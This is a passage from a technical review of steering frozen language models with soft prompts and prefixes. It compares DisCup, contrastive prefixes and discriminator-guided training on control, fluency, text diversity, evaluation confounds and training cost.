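Plain soft prompts produce the least varied text, or close to it, in every column. Their distinct-2 scores are about 0.15 lower than those of DExperts, or roughly 15 fewer different word pairs per hundred. DisCup closes almost the whole gap on toxicity avoidance but almost none of it on sentiment.

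The table leaves out PPLM because its high distinct-1 on positive text, 0.39, comes from a smaller pool, which raises the score. Liu, Sap and colleagues, who generated the PPLM texts, ran it on only a tenth of the openings because it took 25 seconds per continuation. The counting method affects the score just as much. For positive steering, DExperts scores 0.56 on distinct-1 when Liu, Sap and colleagues count within each opening's 25 continuations, and 0.18 when Zhang and Song pool across openings.

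### How much film reviews contribute

Training on film reviews may not be why the plain sentiment prompts produced monotonous text, even though most of their outputs mentioned films. DisCup's positive prompt cut the share of outputs with a film word from 69.6% to 3.2%, but distinct-2 rose only from 0.48 to 0.50. For negative text, film words also almost disappeared, and distinct-2 fell slightly, from 0.49 to 0.48.

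Film words have little effect on the distinct-2 score. Suppose 70% of 20-word outputs contain one film word. Each film word belongs to two word pairs, so film words affect about 1.4 of the 19 pairs in an average output, or 7%. Normally 63% of those pairs would be new. Even if they were all repeats, distinct-2 would fall by less than 0.05, which is at most a third of the gap to DExperts. Stock phrases that reviewers use without naming a film could add to this loss, and the film-word count misses them.

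Liu, Sap and colleagues also fully fine-tuned GPT-2 on the positive film reviews and generated from it directly. The model steered nearly everything towards films, and its perplexity was 64.3, compared with 29.3 for frozen GPT-2 Large. Its output was about as varied as the frozen model's, with distinct-n scores of 0.59, 0.86 and 0.85 against 0.58, 0.84 and 0.84. These scores measure variety within each opening, so they would not reveal the same film phrases recurring across thousands of openings, but they do show that a model can imitate a narrow corpus and still give 25 differently worded continuations of the same opening.

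A soft prompt may repeat the phrases that reviews share more often than a fully fine-tuned model does, because it is too small to store the many individual ways of phrasing a verdict that the fine-tuned model can. No experiment has compared the two on the same reviews with the same sampling.

The "full fine-tuning" row does not provide that comparison either, because Liu, Sap and colleagues trained that model on about 265,000 web documents that a classifier had rated positive, a far broader collection than film reviews.

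### Whether the attribute itself narrows the text

Zhang and Song attribute DisCup's uneven results to the attribute being controlled. They argue that non-toxic text covers a wide range, so a prompt that imitates it produces varied output, while positive film reviews cover a much narrower range.

Zhang and Song's table counts against this explanation. If the breadth of non-toxic text were enough, the plain soft prompt should have benefited most, because they trained it only to imitate the whole collection of non-toxic comments. But it scored 0.47 on distinct-2, no better than on sentiment. DExperts, GeDi and the fully fine-tuned model also score about the same on both tasks. Only DisCup and the method that applies a discriminator during generation score very differently on the two tasks, so the explanation probably involves the discriminator.

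Training settings can't explain the difference in variety between negative sentiment and toxicity, because Zhang and Song used 110 candidate tokens and a temperature of 0.01 for both. The temperature controls how strongly training favours the candidates that the discriminator scores highest. At 0.01, a token that scores 0.01 below the top candidate gets about 37% of its weight, and one that scores 0.1 below gets almost none.

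After a harmless opening, most of the likely next words keep the text harmless, so their scores would be close together and dozens of tokens would share the weight. When the goal is negative sentiment, a few words such as "bad" or "pointless" may score well above the rest and take nearly all of the weight. Variety would then depend on how many next words satisfy the discriminator. This explanation fits DisCup's diversity scores better than the breadth of the training text does, but it is a conjecture. Zhang and Song do not report how many candidates share the weight, and the method that applies a discriminator during generation doesn't fit the explanation well, because its negative text was as varied as its non-toxic text.

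Steering towards an attribute seems to reduce variety only a little when the method doesn't concentrate on a few words. When DExperts steered towards positive text, distinct-n among continuations of the same opening was 0.56, 0.83 and 0.83, hardly below the frozen model's scores. For negative steering it was 0.60, 0.84 and 0.83. On toxicity, Liu, Sap and colleagues found 0.58, 0.84 and 0.84 for DExperts and 0.58, 0.85 and 0.85 for the frozen model. Positive text can therefore be nearly as varied as ordinary text, at least among continuations of one opening.

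### Ten candidates or ninety per cent

The biggest problem with the comparison in the first table is that the sampling procedure differed between methods. Zhang and Song sampled from the ten most likely tokens for both kinds of soft prompt. The texts they reused from Liu, Sap and colleagues for DExperts, GeDi and full fine-tuning came from nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which samples from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%.

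The two rules differ most where the model is unsure. After "the United States of", a single token may cover 90% of the probability, but after "The clinic has opened a", it may take hundreds. Sampling from the top ten keeps only ten of them, which reduces variety at the positions where outputs would otherwise diverge. GeDi also had the advantage of a repetition penalty of 1.2, which lowers the scores of tokens already in the text.

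Zhang and Song measured the effect of sampling depth on DisCup with 5,000 neutral openings and positive sentiment as the target.

| Tokens kept | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 | Perplexity | Control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 38.6 | 95.3 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 48.0 | 95.0 |
| 30 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 76.6 | 93.6 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 92.5 | 92.7 |

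Sampling from the 50 most likely tokens instead of the top 10 raises distinct-2 from 0.51 to 0.57 and lowers control by about two points. DExperts scored 0.63 on distinct-2, so the wider sampling closes half of the gap on that measure, as it does on distinct-1, and all of it on distinct-3. Nucleus sampling keeps more than 50 tokens when the model is very uncertain, so using it for every method might narrow the gap further.

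The extra variety comes with higher perplexity, which nearly doubles to 92.5, compared with 60.6 for DExperts. Interpolating between the rows for 10 and 30 tokens suggests that DisCup would match DExperts' perplexity at a distinct-2 of about 0.53, which closes only a sixth of the gap. Sampling therefore explains about a sixth of DisCup's shortfall on positive sentiment if the developer holds perplexity at DExperts' level, and about half otherwise.

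The lower perplexity figure is probably too low. Zhang and Song computed perplexity with GPT-2 large, the same model that generated the text. Text sampled from a model's ten most likely tokens will usually have low perplexity under that model, so narrow sampling gets a good fluency score almost by construction. A different reference model, or human readers, might rate the outputs sampled from the top 50 tokens higher.

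No such table exists for plain soft prompts. If they gained the same 0.06 from deeper sampling, their distinct-2 on positive text would rise from 0.48 to 0.54, still 0.09 below DExperts. In the toxicity results, DisCup reached a distinct-2 of 0.62 while sampling from only ten tokens, and the plain soft prompt got 0.47 with the same sampling rule. Narrow sampling lowers variety, but it does not force distinct-2 down to 0.5, so something in plain training must account for the rest of the loss.

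Sampling from many tokens doesn't guarantee variety. The method that applies a discriminator during generation sampled from 70 tokens, but its variety score was only 0.52 for positive text, compared with 0.68 for negative text. Its perplexity on positive text was 229, so that text was odd as well as repetitive.

### Variety in the re-test

In the re-test by Lorandi and Belz, neither of the two systems with trained vectors has the least varied output. The table gives distinct-1 and distinct-2 for sentiment control as percentages, grouped by maximum output length because longer texts lower both scores.

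| System | Maximum tokens | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts, apparently unsteered | 20 | 13.2 | 56.1 |
| DisCup | 20 | 9.5 | 52.8 |
| BOLT | 50 | 7.9 | 43.0 |
| Prior CTG | 50 | 7.7 | 38.8 |
| CAT-PAW | 50 | 5.6 | 33.8 |
| PPLM | 50 | 5.7 | 32.7 |
| GeDi | 100 | 10.1 | 62.8 |
| Falcon, plain instruction | 100 | 5.1 | 33.2 |
| LLaMa2, plain instruction | 100 | 5.2 | 32.3 |

The top two rows are the most informative. The apparently unsteered DExperts is a rough baseline for GPT-2 large. DisCup uses the same frozen model and length, and its distinct-2 is 3.3 points lower, compared with a gap of 13 points in the original paper. Its distinct-1 is 9.5 against 13.2, a proportionally larger gap. The discriminator-trained soft prompt therefore loses some variety, but far less than the 2022 comparison suggested.

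Among the 50-token systems, Prior CTG, which uses prefixes, scores five or six points higher than PPLM and CAT-PAW, which both sampled from the ten most likely tokens. This lead is uncertain because the standard deviations are between three and six points.

GeDi's distinct-2 is almost twice as high as LLaMa2's, although both had the same maximum length and sampled from 50 tokens. GeDi used a repetition penalty and LLaMa2 did not, and LLaMa2 is also tuned to follow instructions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either difference. Adding two worked examples to LLaMa2's prompt raised its distinct-2 from 32.3 to 41.8, but perplexity rose from 47 to 1,481 and control fell by almost nine points. Some of the added variety was probably broken text, which distinct-n does not distinguish from original writing.

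Prior CTG's output was more varied when it controlled topic (distinct-2 of 47.9) than when it controlled sentiment (38.8), while GeDi and LLaMa2 each scored about the same on both. This difference would be expected if a prefix picks up the limited variety of its training texts, but nobody has tested whether Prior CTG's sentiment texts were less varied than its topic texts. CTRL scored only 4.2 on topic. Its texts could be up to 256 tokens long, and Lorandi and Belz list no sampling setting for it, so the score may reflect how it generated text more than how it controls topic.

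### Newer models

Recent work on variety has mostly compared base models, which only continue text, with versions tuned to follow instructions. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that the instruction-tuned models' output was significantly less varied in both wording and meaning. It also tracked two OLMo models with seven billion weights through each stage of tuning. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, reduced variety much more than supervised fine-tuning did. Supervised fine-tuning maximises the probability of example texts, as plain training of a prefix does, so this objective may not be the one that reduces variety most. However, the OLMo models were tuned by updating all their weights, so the result may not hold when only a prefix is trained.

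In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), preference tuning reduced variety of wording and syntax in programming tasks but increased it in creative writing. When the measure took output quality into account, tuned models were more varied in meaning than base models. The same tuned model could therefore seem more or less varied than its base model, depending on the task and on whether the measure compares wording or meaning.

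Text placed before the input can also narrow the output. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that chat templates, the fixed formatting that wraps a user's message, significantly reduce the variety of meanings and topics in the output of instruction-tuned models. A prefix occupies the same place, so a developer who adds one to a chat model may mistake the template's effect for the prefix's unless they measure the template's effect separately.

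The closest evidence on adapters concerns the layout of answers. In *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A* (2026), adapters trained on course material made answers follow the template of the training answers, and the share of answers with the expected solution and method parts rose from near zero to 100%. The training was meant to produce this uniformity, but it would be a defect in a writing assistant.

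None of these studies isolates the effect of trained vectors, so it is unknown whether a soft prompt on a current instruction-tuned model reduces variety further than tuning and the template already have. Even for older models the evidence is scattered. *LaPA$^2$* (2025) strengthened the attention that GPT-2 pays to a trained prefix in texts of 256 tokens, which raised sentiment control from 68.1% to 76.9%. This set-up would be a good test of whether prefixes cause monotony, because strengthening them should then make it worse.

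Researchers still use distinct-n to measure variety in sentiment-control experiments, sometimes on very small samples. *CtrlDiff* (2025), which steers a diffusion language model, reports it for 15 texts per sentiment. Scores from so few texts are weak evidence of how often a model would repeat itself across hundreds of users' requests.

### A fair test

To separate the three causes, a developer can run the same frozen model on the same neutral openings in four conditions:

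- the frozen model without vectors;
- the frozen model without vectors, keeping only the outputs that a classifier labels positive;
- the model with vectors trained on positive texts about many subjects;
- the model with vectors trained on positive film reviews.

Filtering the frozen model's outputs for the desired attribute shows how varied text with that attribute can be without training. About half of the outputs are positive after neutral openings, so filtering requires roughly twice as many generations. Filtering would not work after strongly negative openings, where the frozen model may produce no positive continuations.

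Suppose, with invented numbers, that distinct-2 were 0.64, 0.61, 0.57 and 0.50 in these conditions. The attribute would account for 0.03 of the loss, training on varied texts for another 0.04, and the narrowness of the film reviews for 0.07. With real measurements, the developer would know whether to look for better training texts or to accept the loss as part of the request.

All four conditions need the same sampling rule, with any repetition penalty switched off, and the same number of outputs per opening. The texts also need to be the same length, which a maximum length doesn't ensure because some outputs stop early. The developer can cut every text to its first 20 words and discard any that are shorter, as long as each condition keeps the same number of texts. Repeating the test at three or four sampling depths and plotting distinct-2 against perplexity shows whether one method is more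 varied at equal fluency or only samples more widely. The model used to measure perplexity should not be the one that wrote the text.

Distinct-n is also worth counting both within openings and across them. A low score within openings would annoy a user who asks for five alternatives and gets near-copies. A low score across openings would matter more to a publisher, whose readers would see the same phrases in every article. Neither count detects paraphrases of the same idea, so the test should also include either a measure of similarity in meaning or a person who spends half an hour reading fifty continuations of the doctors' sentence.

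## Adding opposite examples or a discriminator to training

Plain training uses only texts that have the attribute, and it trains the vectors to promote everything those texts have in common. A developer can correct this during training by including texts with the opposite attribute or by using a discriminator to choose which words the vectors should favour. The result is still an ordinary prefix or soft prompt in front of a frozen model, so generation needs one run of the model per token, whereas focused prefix tuning needs two.

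### Contrastive prefixes

Qian and colleagues train the prefixes for all the values of an attribute together, for example one for positive and one for negative sentiment. For a text $x$ with label $y$, and with $H_y$ as the prefix for that label, they minimise

$$\mathcal L=\omega_1\Big[-\log p(x\mid H_y)\Big]+\omega_2\Big[-\log\frac{p(x\mid H_y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x\mid H_{y'})}\Big].$$

The term weighted by $\omega_1$ is the usual language-modelling loss. The fraction's numerator is the probability the frozen model assigns to the whole text given the correct prefix, and the denominator sums that probability over all the prefixes. If all labels are equally common, Bayes' rule implies that the fraction is the probability that the text belongs to label $y$. The prefixes therefore act as a classifier, so the method needs no separate discriminator. Qian and colleagues set $\omega_1$ to 0.8 and $\omega_2$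 to 0.2.

Suppose a positive review has a log-probability of −100 with the positive prefix and −101 with the negative one. The fraction is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73, and its loss is 0.31. Training can reduce this loss by making the review more likely under the positive prefix or less likely under the negative one. Once the gap reaches 5, the fraction is 0.993 and the loss is under 0.01, so it has almost no further effect on training. A gap of 5 is small for a long text, since a 200-token review reaches it with an average difference of only 0.025 per token. This may be why the contrast hardly affected fluency when the target was sentiment.

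The table compares plain and contrastive prefixes for GPT-2 medium. It shows control or toxicity in percent, with perplexity in brackets. Lower toxicity is better.

| Target | Plain prefix | Contrastive prefix | Contrastive prefix, 24 examples per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 65.1 (14.1) | 79.9 (14.3) | 66.9 (21.1) |
| Positive sentiment | 75.5 (13.7) | 83.3 (14.0) | 81.3 (19.4) |
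| Topic, 4 choices | 85.5 (24.3) | 91.6 (22.7) | 81.5 (56.3) |
| Topic, 14 choices | 56.5 (25.2) | 90.3 (35.4) | 80.6 (45.0) |
| Toxicity | 51.7 (78.7) | 21.7 (85.3) | 18.8 (95.3) |

Contrastive training helps most where plain training did worst. With fourteen encyclopaedia topics, the loss now rewards a prefix for favouring words that the other thirteen prefixes make unlikely, so the prefix learns what sets its topic apart. For toxicity, the training set now contains insults, and the loss penalises the prefix for civil text when it makes them probable. Fluency falls little further in this case, because the plain prefix had already doubled the frozen model's perplexity of 37.

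Twenty-four examples per label were enough for strong control, though the text became less fluent. More data did not steadily reduce toxicity, which was 18.8% with 24 examples, 31.1% with 1,000 and 21.7% with the full set, all far below the plain prefix's 51.7%. Qian and colleagues used a single random seed, so differences of ten points between these runs may be noise.

The contrast does not remove carry-over. Both sentiment prefixes learn from film reviews, so both make "film" more likely and the word cancels out of the fraction. The plain-training part of the loss, which has four times the weight, still makes the word more likely. Qian and colleagues did not count film words, but one of their samples shows the problem. The model was asked to continue "The book" with negative text, but it switched to a film within a dozen words and ended with the narrator looking forward to enjoying it.

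### Whether people see the improvement

Qian and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare completions from several systems and pick the one that best matched the attribute and the one that was best written. Three workers judged each of 100 comparisons per task, and the majority decided. For sentiment, workers chose the contrastive prefix as the best match 34% of the time, the written prompt 29%, the decoding-time method GeDi 21% and PPLM 16%. They most often chose the written prompt as the best written (38%, against 22% for the prefix). For topic, they most often chose GeDi as the best match (49%, against 34% for the prefix) and the prefix as the best written (54%, against 29% for the written prompt).

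These ratings are weak evidence for the method. A lead of five points in 100 comparisons could easily be chance, and agreement between workers was low, at 0.39 for sentiment and 0.30 for topic, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Workers also tended to pick the better-written text when several matched the attribute, which would help explain why GeDi did so badly in these ratings even though a classifier scored it at 96% or more on sentiment. The plain prefix was not among the choices, so the ratings don't show whether the contrast made a difference to readers.

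*Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared plain and contrastive prefixes as baselines for its own decoding-time method, scoring sentiment with a classifier trained on Yelp reviews. Contrastive training raised sentiment control from 62.2% to 75.7% and topic control from 72.7% to 88.5%. Three annotators also rated how well 100 texts per task matched the attribute, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average rating rose from 2.28 to 2.77 for sentiment and from 2.85 to 3.31 for topic. Zhong and colleagues ran the published code of every baseline except the contrastive prefixes, so their version may differ from the original, though the gains are of similar size.

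### DisCup: choosing among the frozen model's own words

In DisCup, Zhang and Song use the training text only as context, and its next word is no longer the target. For the doctors' sentence, the frozen model first lists its $k$ most likely next tokens without the soft prompt. A discriminator then gives each candidate $c$ a score $d_c$, the probability that the text so far is positive with $c$ attached. For sentiment, the discriminator is a copy of GPT-2 small that Zhang and Song fine-tuned on the film-review sentences of SST-5.

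A softmax with temperature $\alpha$ turns the scores into weights:

$$s_c=\frac{e^{d_c/\alpha}}{\sum_{c'}e^{d_{c'}/\alpha}},\qquad s'_c=\frac{e^{(1-d_c)/\alpha}}{\sum_{c'}e^{(1-d_{c'})/\alpha}}.$$

The weights $s_c$ are largest for the candidates that best fit the attribute, and $s'_c$ for those that fit it worst. With $P$ as the soft prompt, training minimises the sum of two losses at every position:

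$$\mathcal L_{\text{like}}=-\sum_c s_c\log p(c\mid x_{<t},P),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{unlike}}=-\sum_c s'_c\log\big(1-p(c\mid x_{<t},P)\big).$$

The likelihood loss raises the probability of candidates that score well, and the unlikelihood loss lowers the probability of those that score badly. Neither loss uses the sentiment label of the training text, so both positive and negative reviews serve as contexts.

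This also explains how DisCup avoids carry-over. After the word "This" in a film review, DisCup raises the probability of whichever of the frozen model's likely next words scores as most positive, so it does not specifically favour "film".

Zhang and Song used a temperature of 0.005 for positive text, which concentrates nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring tokens. Suppose three candidates for the doctors' sentence are "happily" with a score of 0.90, "and" with 0.89, and "but" with 0.50. Relative to "happily", "and" gets a weight of $e^{-0.01/0.005}=e^{-2}$, or 0.14, and "but" gets $e^{-80}$, which is effectively zero. After normalising, the weights are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0, and the unlikelihood weights all fall on "but".

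A gap of 0.01 is almost certainly smaller than the discriminator's margin of error, yet it makes "happily" nearly the only target. The weights also ignore each word's probability under the frozen model. Even if that model gives "and" a probability of 0.30 and "happily" 0.0005, the likelihood loss is lowest when the steered model gives "happily" a probability of 0.88. Ten vectors cannot push the model that far in every context, but training pushes it in that direction.

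The frozen model's probabilities only determine which words enter the top $k$, so a larger $k$ admits more words with low probability under that model. Zhang and Song tried values of $k$ up to 110 and found, as expected, that larger values gave better control but higher perplexity. They chose $k = 70$ for positive text and $k = 110$ for the other targets.

A different target would avoid the problem. Decoding-time methods commonly multiply the two kinds of evidence, which Zhong and colleagues write as

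$$p(c\mid x_{<t},a)\propto p(a\mid x_{<t},c)^{\omega}\;p(c\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $a$ is the attribute and $\omega$ the strength of control. If "but" has a frozen probability of 0.20 and $\omega$ is 5, the three candidates get weights of about 0.002 for "happily", 0.96 for "and" and 0.04 for "but". The target still favours positive words, but it chooses one that fits the sentence. Zhang and Song did not train a soft prompt towards weights of this kind.

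### What DisCup gains, and from which loss

The table shows results for GPT-2 large on the same web openings, and with the same film-word count, as before.

| Target and training | Control, neutral openings (%) | Control, opposing openings (%) | Perplexity | Film words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, plain | 78.1 | 40.9 | 38.2 | 69.6 |
| Positive, likelihood loss only | 91.6 | 49.9 | 44.2 | 3.9 |
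| Positive, both losses | 95.0 | 65.0 | 48.7 | 3.2 |
| Negative, plain | 73.2 | 49.3 | 39.6 | 56.6 |
| Negative, likelihood loss only | 90.6 | 60.8 | 36.7 | 3.5 |
| Negative, both losses | 93.6 | 68.8 | 45.6 | 3.0 |

Replacing the target removes nearly all the film words and accounts for most of the gain on neutral openings. The unlikelihood loss adds only about three points there, but on opposing openings it adds 15 points for positive text and 8 for negative.

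A gradient calculation in Zhang and Song's appendix suggests why. In the simplified case of one wanted and one unwanted token, each loss contributes a downward push of $p$ on the unwanted token's score before the softmax, where $p$ is that token's current probability, for a total of $2p$. The push is therefore strong only when the unwanted word is already likely, as a gloomy word is after an unhappy opening. Toxic words are rare after a harmless opening, and there the unlikelihood loss barely changed the average toxicity probability, which was 0.066 without it and 0.064 with it, against 0.108 for the plain soft prompt. This explanation of the ablation is an inference, but it fits both tasks.

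The five raters who had marked the plain soft prompt down for fit preferred DisCup. They gave it 7.8 out of 10 for sentiment, compared with 5.3 for the plain soft prompt and 5.8 for DExperts. DisCup also scored highest for fit with the opening (7.1) and fluency (6.9), but the sample is so small that only the gap in sentiment is large enough to take seriously. DisCup's continuation of the doctors' sentence, where the plain soft prompt had introduced a film, mentions others who have helped and adds, "We want to be part of their success".

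The soft prompt needs little training data. Zhang and Song trained it on unlabelled text drawn at random from web pages, and control was competitive with 1,000 samples and best with more than 5,000. A developer can therefore train the prompt without using film reviews as contexts, though the discriminator still needs labelled examples.

DisCup reports two limits. Because every target comes from the frozen model, a poor model will supply awkward candidates and the soft prompt will learn to produce them. The method was also hard to apply to tasks that require specific content, such as describing a table. The first limit should be less of a problem with today's models than with GPT-2, but DisCup's published tests stop at GPT-2 large. The mathematics soft prompt that Zhang and colleagues analysed suggests that a soft prompt in a model of 20 billion weights has the capacity for such training,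 although that prompt was trained to imitate a working language model, not a classifier's ranking of words.

### Training through the discriminator's gradients

DisCup scores one next word at a time, while *Plug and Play with Prompts* (Ajwani, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) scores a whole continuation. The model is given the soft prompt followed by an opening, and generates a fixed number of tokens. A discriminator classifies the result, and training backpropagates the classification error through the generated text to the soft prompt.

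Gradients can't pass through the discrete choice of a word, so Ajwani and colleagues replace the choice with a softmax at low temperature. If the two best tokens have scores of 5 and 4 and the temperature is 0.1, the softmax gives the better one more than 99.99% of the weight. Multiplying these weights by the embedding table gives a vector that is very close to the chosen word's embedding but still changes smoothly with the soft prompt. The generator takes this vector as its next input, and the discriminator takes it in place of a word. The two models must therefore share a vocabulary, so Ajwani and colleagues used GPT-2 small as the discriminator for GPT-2 large.

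They found that the soft prompt could satisfy the discriminator with incoherent text. To keep the steered model's predictions close to the frozen model's, they added a fluency loss with a weight of 0.15. This loss is the cross-entropy between the model's token probabilities with and without the soft prompt. The table gives the share of outputs in the requested style according to an external classifier, with perplexity in brackets.

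| Soft prompt for GPT-2 large | Sentiment, film reviews | Sentiment, Yelp | Formality | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 (12.5) | 39.6 (11.7) | 19.8 (7.9) | 24.0 (9.8) |
| Discriminator loss only | 35.4 (60.3) | 41.7 (81.7) | 77.1 (64.9) | 44.8 (96.6) |
| With fluency loss | 61.5 (25.0) | 57.3 (20.6) | 82.3 (24.9) | 58.9 (26.2) |
| With fluency loss, best of 3 drafts | 92.7 (24.6) | 91.7 (20.4) | 88.5 (22.8) | 79.2 (25.8) |

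The fluency loss improved control as well as fluency. With the discriminator loss alone, sentiment control was barely better than without a soft prompt, even though the discriminator's error fell throughout training.

Ajwani and colleagues report that they picked the best of three drafts by its perplexity and diversity, which should barely change the share of drafts in the right style. On Yelp, however, that share rose from 57.3% to 91.7%. If each draft has a 57.3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is $1-0.427^3$, or 92.2%. The reported score is thus nearly what a developer would get by picking whichever draft had the right sentiment. The single-draft scores are the safer measure of the soft prompt. On those, it trails GeDi on both sentiment tasks and on toxicity but beats it on formality, and its perplexity is much lower on every task.

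Training the soft prompts took only 480 short openings per task, written by GPT-4. The discriminators needed far more data, from 4,000 labelled comments for toxicity to 96,000 sentences for formality. The method therefore needs little new data only if the developer already has a good classifier. In a further test with 4,800 general openings, control improved steadily as Ajwani and colleagues lengthened the soft prompt from 25 to 150 vectors and as they moved from the smallest GPT-2 to the largest.

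### When contrast damages the task

In all these experiments, the model continues an opening freely. Knappich and Schrader (2023), in *Controllable Active-Passive Voice Generation using Prefix Tuning*, instead required the text to convey given facts from WebNLG, in either the active or the passive voice. They first trained a five-position prefix for GPT-2 on the task, froze it, and then trained two more positions for each voice in three different ways.

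Contrastive training used facts that WebNLG expresses in both the active and the passive voice. The loss rewards the words of the requested sentence and penalises words that occur only in its counterpart, with three times as much weight on the penalty. If the target is "Apollo 8 is operated by NASA" and the counterpart is "The Apollo 8 operator is NASA", training lowers the probability of "The" and "operator".

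| Training of the voice vectors | Correct voice (%) | BLEU on WebNLG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 54.3 |
| Plain | 76.4 | 53.2 |
| With a classifier | 78.1 | 53.3 |
| Contrastive | 95.2 | 44.7 |

Contrastive training gave by far the best control but lowered BLEU by nearly ten points. Some outputs repeated a word until they reached the length limit, as in "California, California, California", and others left out facts. One described a novel written in English as "in the English language". These errors probably occur because the penalty applies to ordinary words that other sentences need, including "The". The paired data may also have contributed, since it had 1,858 training examples, compared with 11,516 in the unpaired set.

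The classifier's failure is more surprising, because Knappich and Schrader found that it could recognise a sentence's voice from the model's internal activations at the last five tokens with 100% accuracy. They tried weights for its loss from 1 to 999, and neither voice accuracy nor BLEU changed by much more than a point. This may be because a perfect classifier has almost no error to pass back to the vectors. During training the model reads the correct sentence, so its activations already reveal the right voice, whatever the vectors do. DisCup avoids this because its discriminator scores alternatives to the next word, which differ even when the text so far is correct.

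The open-ended experiments could not have revealed this kind of loss, because the models had no given facts to preserve. A developer who wants to rewrite a clinic's press release in a cheerful tone should therefore measure whether the new version keeps the facts, and start with a small weight on the contrast.

### What the vectors inherit from the discriminator

A soft prompt trained with a discriminator also learns the discriminator's mistakes. If the discriminator classifies every use of "wonderful" as positive, even when it is ironic, training will reward the prompt for ironic uses too. Contrastive prefixes are trained without an outside discriminator, but errors in the labels of their training texts affect them in the same way.

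The risk is greatest when nothing ties the vectors to the language model. Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, studied a related set-up in which a short numerical code, instead of a soft prompt, steers a frozen model with an adapter. They searched for the codes that the system's own attribute classifiers scored highest for the chosen attributes. The search succeeded by that measure, but for models with 124 million to 8 billion weights, an external evaluator found that the generated text matched the attributes only about as often as chance. On restaurant reviews with four attributes, accuracy was between 41% and 47%, with chance at about 42.5%. The codes found by the search lay three to seven times farther from the training codes than working codes did. Penalising this distance raised accuracy to 57.4% with GPT-2 and cut perplexity from about 130 to 20.

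The fluency loss of Ajwani and colleagues serves the same purpose as that penalty, and DisCup's restriction to the frozen model's top $k$ tokens is a looser version of it. Neither stops the vectors from learning a bias that the model can express fluently. Zhang and Song print seven negative continuations by DisCup next to seven by the plain soft prompt for the same openings. All seven of DisCup's contain a negating word such as "no", "never" or "didn't", compared with two of the plain ones. Film-review classifiers may well rely on such words, so a soft prompt could score well by using them in sentences that express no real displeasure. Seven hand-picked samples are weak evidence, but counting negations in a few thousand outputs would take minutes and show whether the pattern holds.

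Later tests suggest that most of DisCup's gain in control is real. The original test could have missed errors specific to DisCup's discriminator, because the classifier that scored the output was trained on the same film-review sentences. Two later studies instead used classifiers trained on Yelp reviews. Zhong and colleagues measured 95.2% sentiment accuracy, and Lorandi and Belz measured 89.1% with a classifier that tends to miss positive text. Zhong and colleagues' annotators also rated DisCup's match with the target sentiment at 3.85 out of 5, against 2.28 for a plain prefix, although DisCup used a larger GPT-2 model and narrower sampling.

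DisCup did less well on fluency. In the re-test by Lorandi and Belz, its text had a perplexity of 117.5, compared with 64.9 for the apparently unsteered DExperts, which uses the same frozen model. DisCup also came twelfth of thirteen entries on SLOR. But raters in the study by Zhong and colleagues gave it 3.47 for fluency, close to the plain prefix's 3.52. The narrower sampling in that study may have helped it.

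A second classifier can't detect errors that both classifiers make, and two sentiment classifiers may share many errors even if they were trained on different reviews. Before training a soft prompt, a developer can quickly test the discriminator on fifty positive sentences that contain a negation, such as "Nobody there has ever turned a patient away". If it marks most of them negative, the soft prompt will probably steer cheerful text away from such sentences, so the developer can first add some of them to the discriminator's training data. After training, reading the outputs on which the two classifiers disagree, along with a random sample of those on which they agree, gives a better estimate of control than either score alone.

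## What a discriminator adds to the cost of training

A soft prompt trained with a discriminator generates text as fast as a plain one, so nearly all the extra computation happens during training. For GPT-2 large, the extra scoring can make training take 1.4 to 26 times as much work as plain training, depending mostly on how the developer organises the computation.

### What plain training costs

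A plain training step needs one forward pass, which runs the text through the frozen model, and one backward pass, which carries the error back to the vectors. Freezing the weights saves only the computation of their gradients and updates, since the error still passes back through the whole model. On graphics processors from the TITAN X generation, Li and Liang needed 0.2 hours per epoch (one pass through the training data) to train a prefix on 22,000 table descriptions, against about 0.3 hours for full fine-tuning. At those rates, their default ten epochs would take roughly two hours with a prefix and three with full fine-tuning.

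Other reported training times are of the same order. For GPT-2 medium, *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* reports an average of three hours per topic prefix and four per sentiment prefix on one P40 GPU. Its method also needs a general prefix, so training all three prefixes for sentiment would take about 12 hours. *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation* (2022) reports that each of its prefix models and discriminators trained within 24 hours on one V100. That is a loose upper bound, since those models had about 120 million trainable parameters or more.

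### One pass for every label

The contrastive loss that Qian and colleagues use compares a text's probability under every prefix, so each text goes through the model once per label, rather than once with its own prefix as in plain training. Contrastive training therefore takes about twice the computation for sentiment, four times for the four news topics and 14 times for the encyclopaedia topics.

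Training compute per text depends as much on the number of epochs as on the number of labels. Qian and colleagues trained for 50 epochs on sentiment, 8 on news and 2 on the encyclopaedia. Multiplied by the number of labels, that makes 100, 32 and 28 passes per text, so the encyclopaedia took the fewest passes even though it had fourteen labels.

Some of this work looks avoidable. The contrast changes a competing prefix in proportion to the probability that the text belongs to that prefix's label. Once the prefixes distinguish the labels, most of these probabilities are close to zero. A program could then run the forward pass for all fourteen prefixes and the backward pass only for the one or two that would still change noticeably. If a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, running two backward passes instead of fourteen would reduce the work per text from the equivalent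 of 42 forward passes to 18. This is an estimate, and Qian and colleagues do not describe such a shortcut.

### Seventy scores for every token

DisCup's extra computation grows with the length of the training texts. For each text, it runs the frozen model once more and computes $k$ discriminator scores at every position, one for each candidate next token. Five thousand texts of 20 tokens have 100,000 positions. With $k=70$, which Zhang and Song used for positive text, the discriminator computes about 7 million scores per epoch, and 42 million over their six epochs.

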